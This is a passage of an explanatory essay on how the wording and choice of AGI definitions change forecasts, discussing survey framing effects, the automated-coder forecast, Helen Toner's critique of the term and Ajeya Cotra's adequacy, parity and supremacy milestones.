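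Probably few of the researchers answered both questions, so few could have contradicted themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that in the previous round, some participants got the question about tasks and others got the one about occupations. If AI Impacts divided them at random, the two groups should have held similar views, so the gap comes from the wording rather than a difference in expertise. Perhaps a list of tasks makes people think of things AI already does, such as translating a page, while an occupation makes them think of a whole person at work.

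Smaller changes in wording also change the forecasts. A survey can ask by what year a milestone is 50% likely, or how likely it is by a given year. The two questions should produce consistent answers, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes "huge framing effects" between them in the 2023 survey. The project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may also attract researchers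 who are especially optimistic about their field.

Comparing the survey with its own earlier rounds is safer, because the definition stayed the same. The median forecast for when machines could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, around the time ChatGPT became popular.

### When AI can do all the coding

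Instead of forecasting AGI, some forecasters choose an ability that they think will matter sooner. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. It wouldn't need to do legal or physical work, but the project considers it important because it could speed up the development of better AI.

Early in 2026, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project gives several reasons, including that METR's time horizons were growing faster than the project had assumed, doubling about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

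This second change lowered the pass mark by a factor of three, but by itself would move the date fairly little. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. Even going from an eight-hour task to a working year of 1,800 hours takes fewer than eight doublings, or about two and a half years. As long as a trend like this continues, raising the pass mark delays the forecast less than one might expect. Requiring a robot or excellence in every profession can delay it much more, because progress in programming is weak evidence of how quickly those abilities will arrive.

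The project's actual model is more complicated, partly because it includes AI speeding up AI research. Between April and December 2025, improvements to the model shifted the project's median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. The project says these improvements changed its views more than all the new evidence about AI did. The milestone and the forecasters stayed the same, so the new method alone moved the date about as much as switching between Metaculus's two definitions.

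### Seven dates that don't form a series

| Milestone | Comparison human | Physical work? | When people made the forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | An AI company's programmers | No | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | A typical college-educated person | No | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | At least some humans | Yes, a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
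| Every task (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Yes | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters) | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | No | April–May 2026 | 2047, if the panel recognizes it by 2100 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation | No | April–May 2026 | 2050, if the panel recognizes it by 2100 |
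| Every occupation (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Yes | December 2024 | 2098 |

The table has AI mastering coding in 2028, assembling a model car in 2032, doing every task in 2042 and outperforming good professionals in 2050, but the last two cannot happen in that order. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can already do nearly everything in the institute's definition, and can also do physical work such as plumbing. Anyone who expects AI to do every task in 2042 should expect it to meet the institute's definition at about the same time or earlier. The dates are in the wrong order because AI Impacts and the institute asked different people, more than a year apart, and only the institute made its date depend on the panel recognizing AGI.

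The same caution applies to claims that experts have changed their minds. The evidence within each series suggests that experts are becoming more optimistic. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in every round of its survey, and Kokotajlo's latest estimate has also moved earlier. Comparing AI Impacts' 2042 with the institute's 2050 could give the opposite impression.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in early October. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and the definition doesn't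 specify how many tasks make "a wide range", so each researcher had to decide.

To measure how much the definition matters, a survey would have to ask similar groups the same question on the same day, changing only the definition. The AI Impacts survey comes closest, but its result is so strange that it may reveal more about how people answer surveys than about AI.

### Is the word still useful?

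If forecasts for "AGI" can differ by decades because of a few words in the definition, people might do better to forecast something else. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for this in *The term AGI is almost useless*. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas rather than a single point. When AI could only filter spam or recognize zip codes, all of those ideas were far off, and the term pointed people in roughly the right direction.

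The best AI systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. If AI had improved evenly, the definitions might all have been met at about the same time, but its abilities are uneven, so long gaps are likely between when one definition is met and when another is. Toner notes that serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. One person may use the term for OpenAI's o3 model with tools, and another for AI that could run civilization without humans.

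Toner thinks people mainly use "AGI" to say one of two things. Some mean that AI still has a lot of room to improve, and they can say that or use the word "superintelligence". Others mean that the world will change dramatically once AI reaches a certain point, and she thinks they should name that point and explain why it matters. She suggests fully automated AI research, which could make AI improve much faster, or AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive job losses. She also suggests AI that no longer needs humans to maintain it, and AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration.

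One possible reply is that the names of most destinations become too vague as people get closer. A driver leaving Edinburgh can say that she is going to London, but on the outskirts she needs an address. Similarly, people can keep using the word "AGI" in general conversation and define it whenever the details matter. Toner would presumably answer that many people don't define it then, or don't notice that they need to.

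Toner's replacements for "AGI" also vary in precision. "As adaptable as humans" raises most of the problems that Chollet and ARC Prize have spent years trying to solve, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. One of Toner's readers predicted that "superintelligence" would soon become as unhelpful a term as "AGI". Toner accepts that the term is fuzzy too, but thinks superintelligence is still far enough from today's AI for the term to be useful.

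AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and denies that there is any such turning point. It argues that a company's announcement of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently, and that if AGI were so momentous, everyone should be able to tell when it had arrived. But an enormous change can lack an obvious starting date, as the Industrial Revolution did. The essay makes a stronger case against waiting for an announcement than for expecting AI's effects to be gradual.

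### What happens if the humans leave?

Cotra's substitutes for AGI are more precise than Toner's. For any industry, she asks how much output would fall if all the people stopped working, and separately how much it would fall if all the machines did. The two losses needn't add up to 100%. Farms would probably lose well over 90% of their output without tractors and other machines, but they would lose all of it without people, because the machines can't run a farm by themselves.

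She uses this to define three stages. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can make at least some progress without people, however badly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow an industry down more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, the industry would do better without people, as in chess, where a human partner can no longer help a good program. Here are some invented numbers for a laboratory that normally makes 100 units of progress a month:

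| Stage | Progress without the people | Progress without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 50 |
| Parity | 30 | 29 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones:

- **AI research adequacy:** AI agents could keep improving AI on their own, perhaps very slowly. Cotra thinks that current agents would get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't be shocked to learn that they had already reached this stage.
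- **AI research parity:** The agents matter more to progress than the human researchers, who may still be better at some important parts of the work. She expects this a couple of years after adequacy.
- **AI research supremacy:** Human researchers only get in the way. She thinks this could follow within another year, because AI would by then be doing the work of millions of researchers.
- **AI production adequacy:** AI and robots could just about run the whole supply chain without people, including the chip factories and power plants.
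- **AI production parity:** Losing the machines would hurt that supply chain more than losing its human workers.
- **AI production supremacy:** People would be worse than useless at making chips or generating power. Cotra thinks that AI this capable would also beat people at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could check.

Her earlier definition of "full automation of AI R&D" falls between parity and supremacy. It requires that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. She admits that the 25% threshold is arbitrary, but anyone who disagrees can propose another number.

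The production milestones are closely related to her self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself after every human had died. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She defended that forecast in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who disagreed about when, or whether, it would happen. She also suggested easier versions of the milestone, based on how many people a given population of AIs would still need and whether those people would have to be experts or could follow the AIs' instructions.

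These milestones would be hard to observe. No company will dismiss its researchers as a test, and Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI when it could only barely do the work. A company could send one team on holiday for a month and let the team's AI agents continue the work. If she is right that today's agents would get stuck within weeks, a month should be long enough to notice.

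Cotra's milestones suit her research on AI takeover better than "AGI" does. But an accountant deciding whether to retrain would find a forecast about bookkeeping more useful than her milestones, because AI could do most bookkeeping long before it could run a chip factory.
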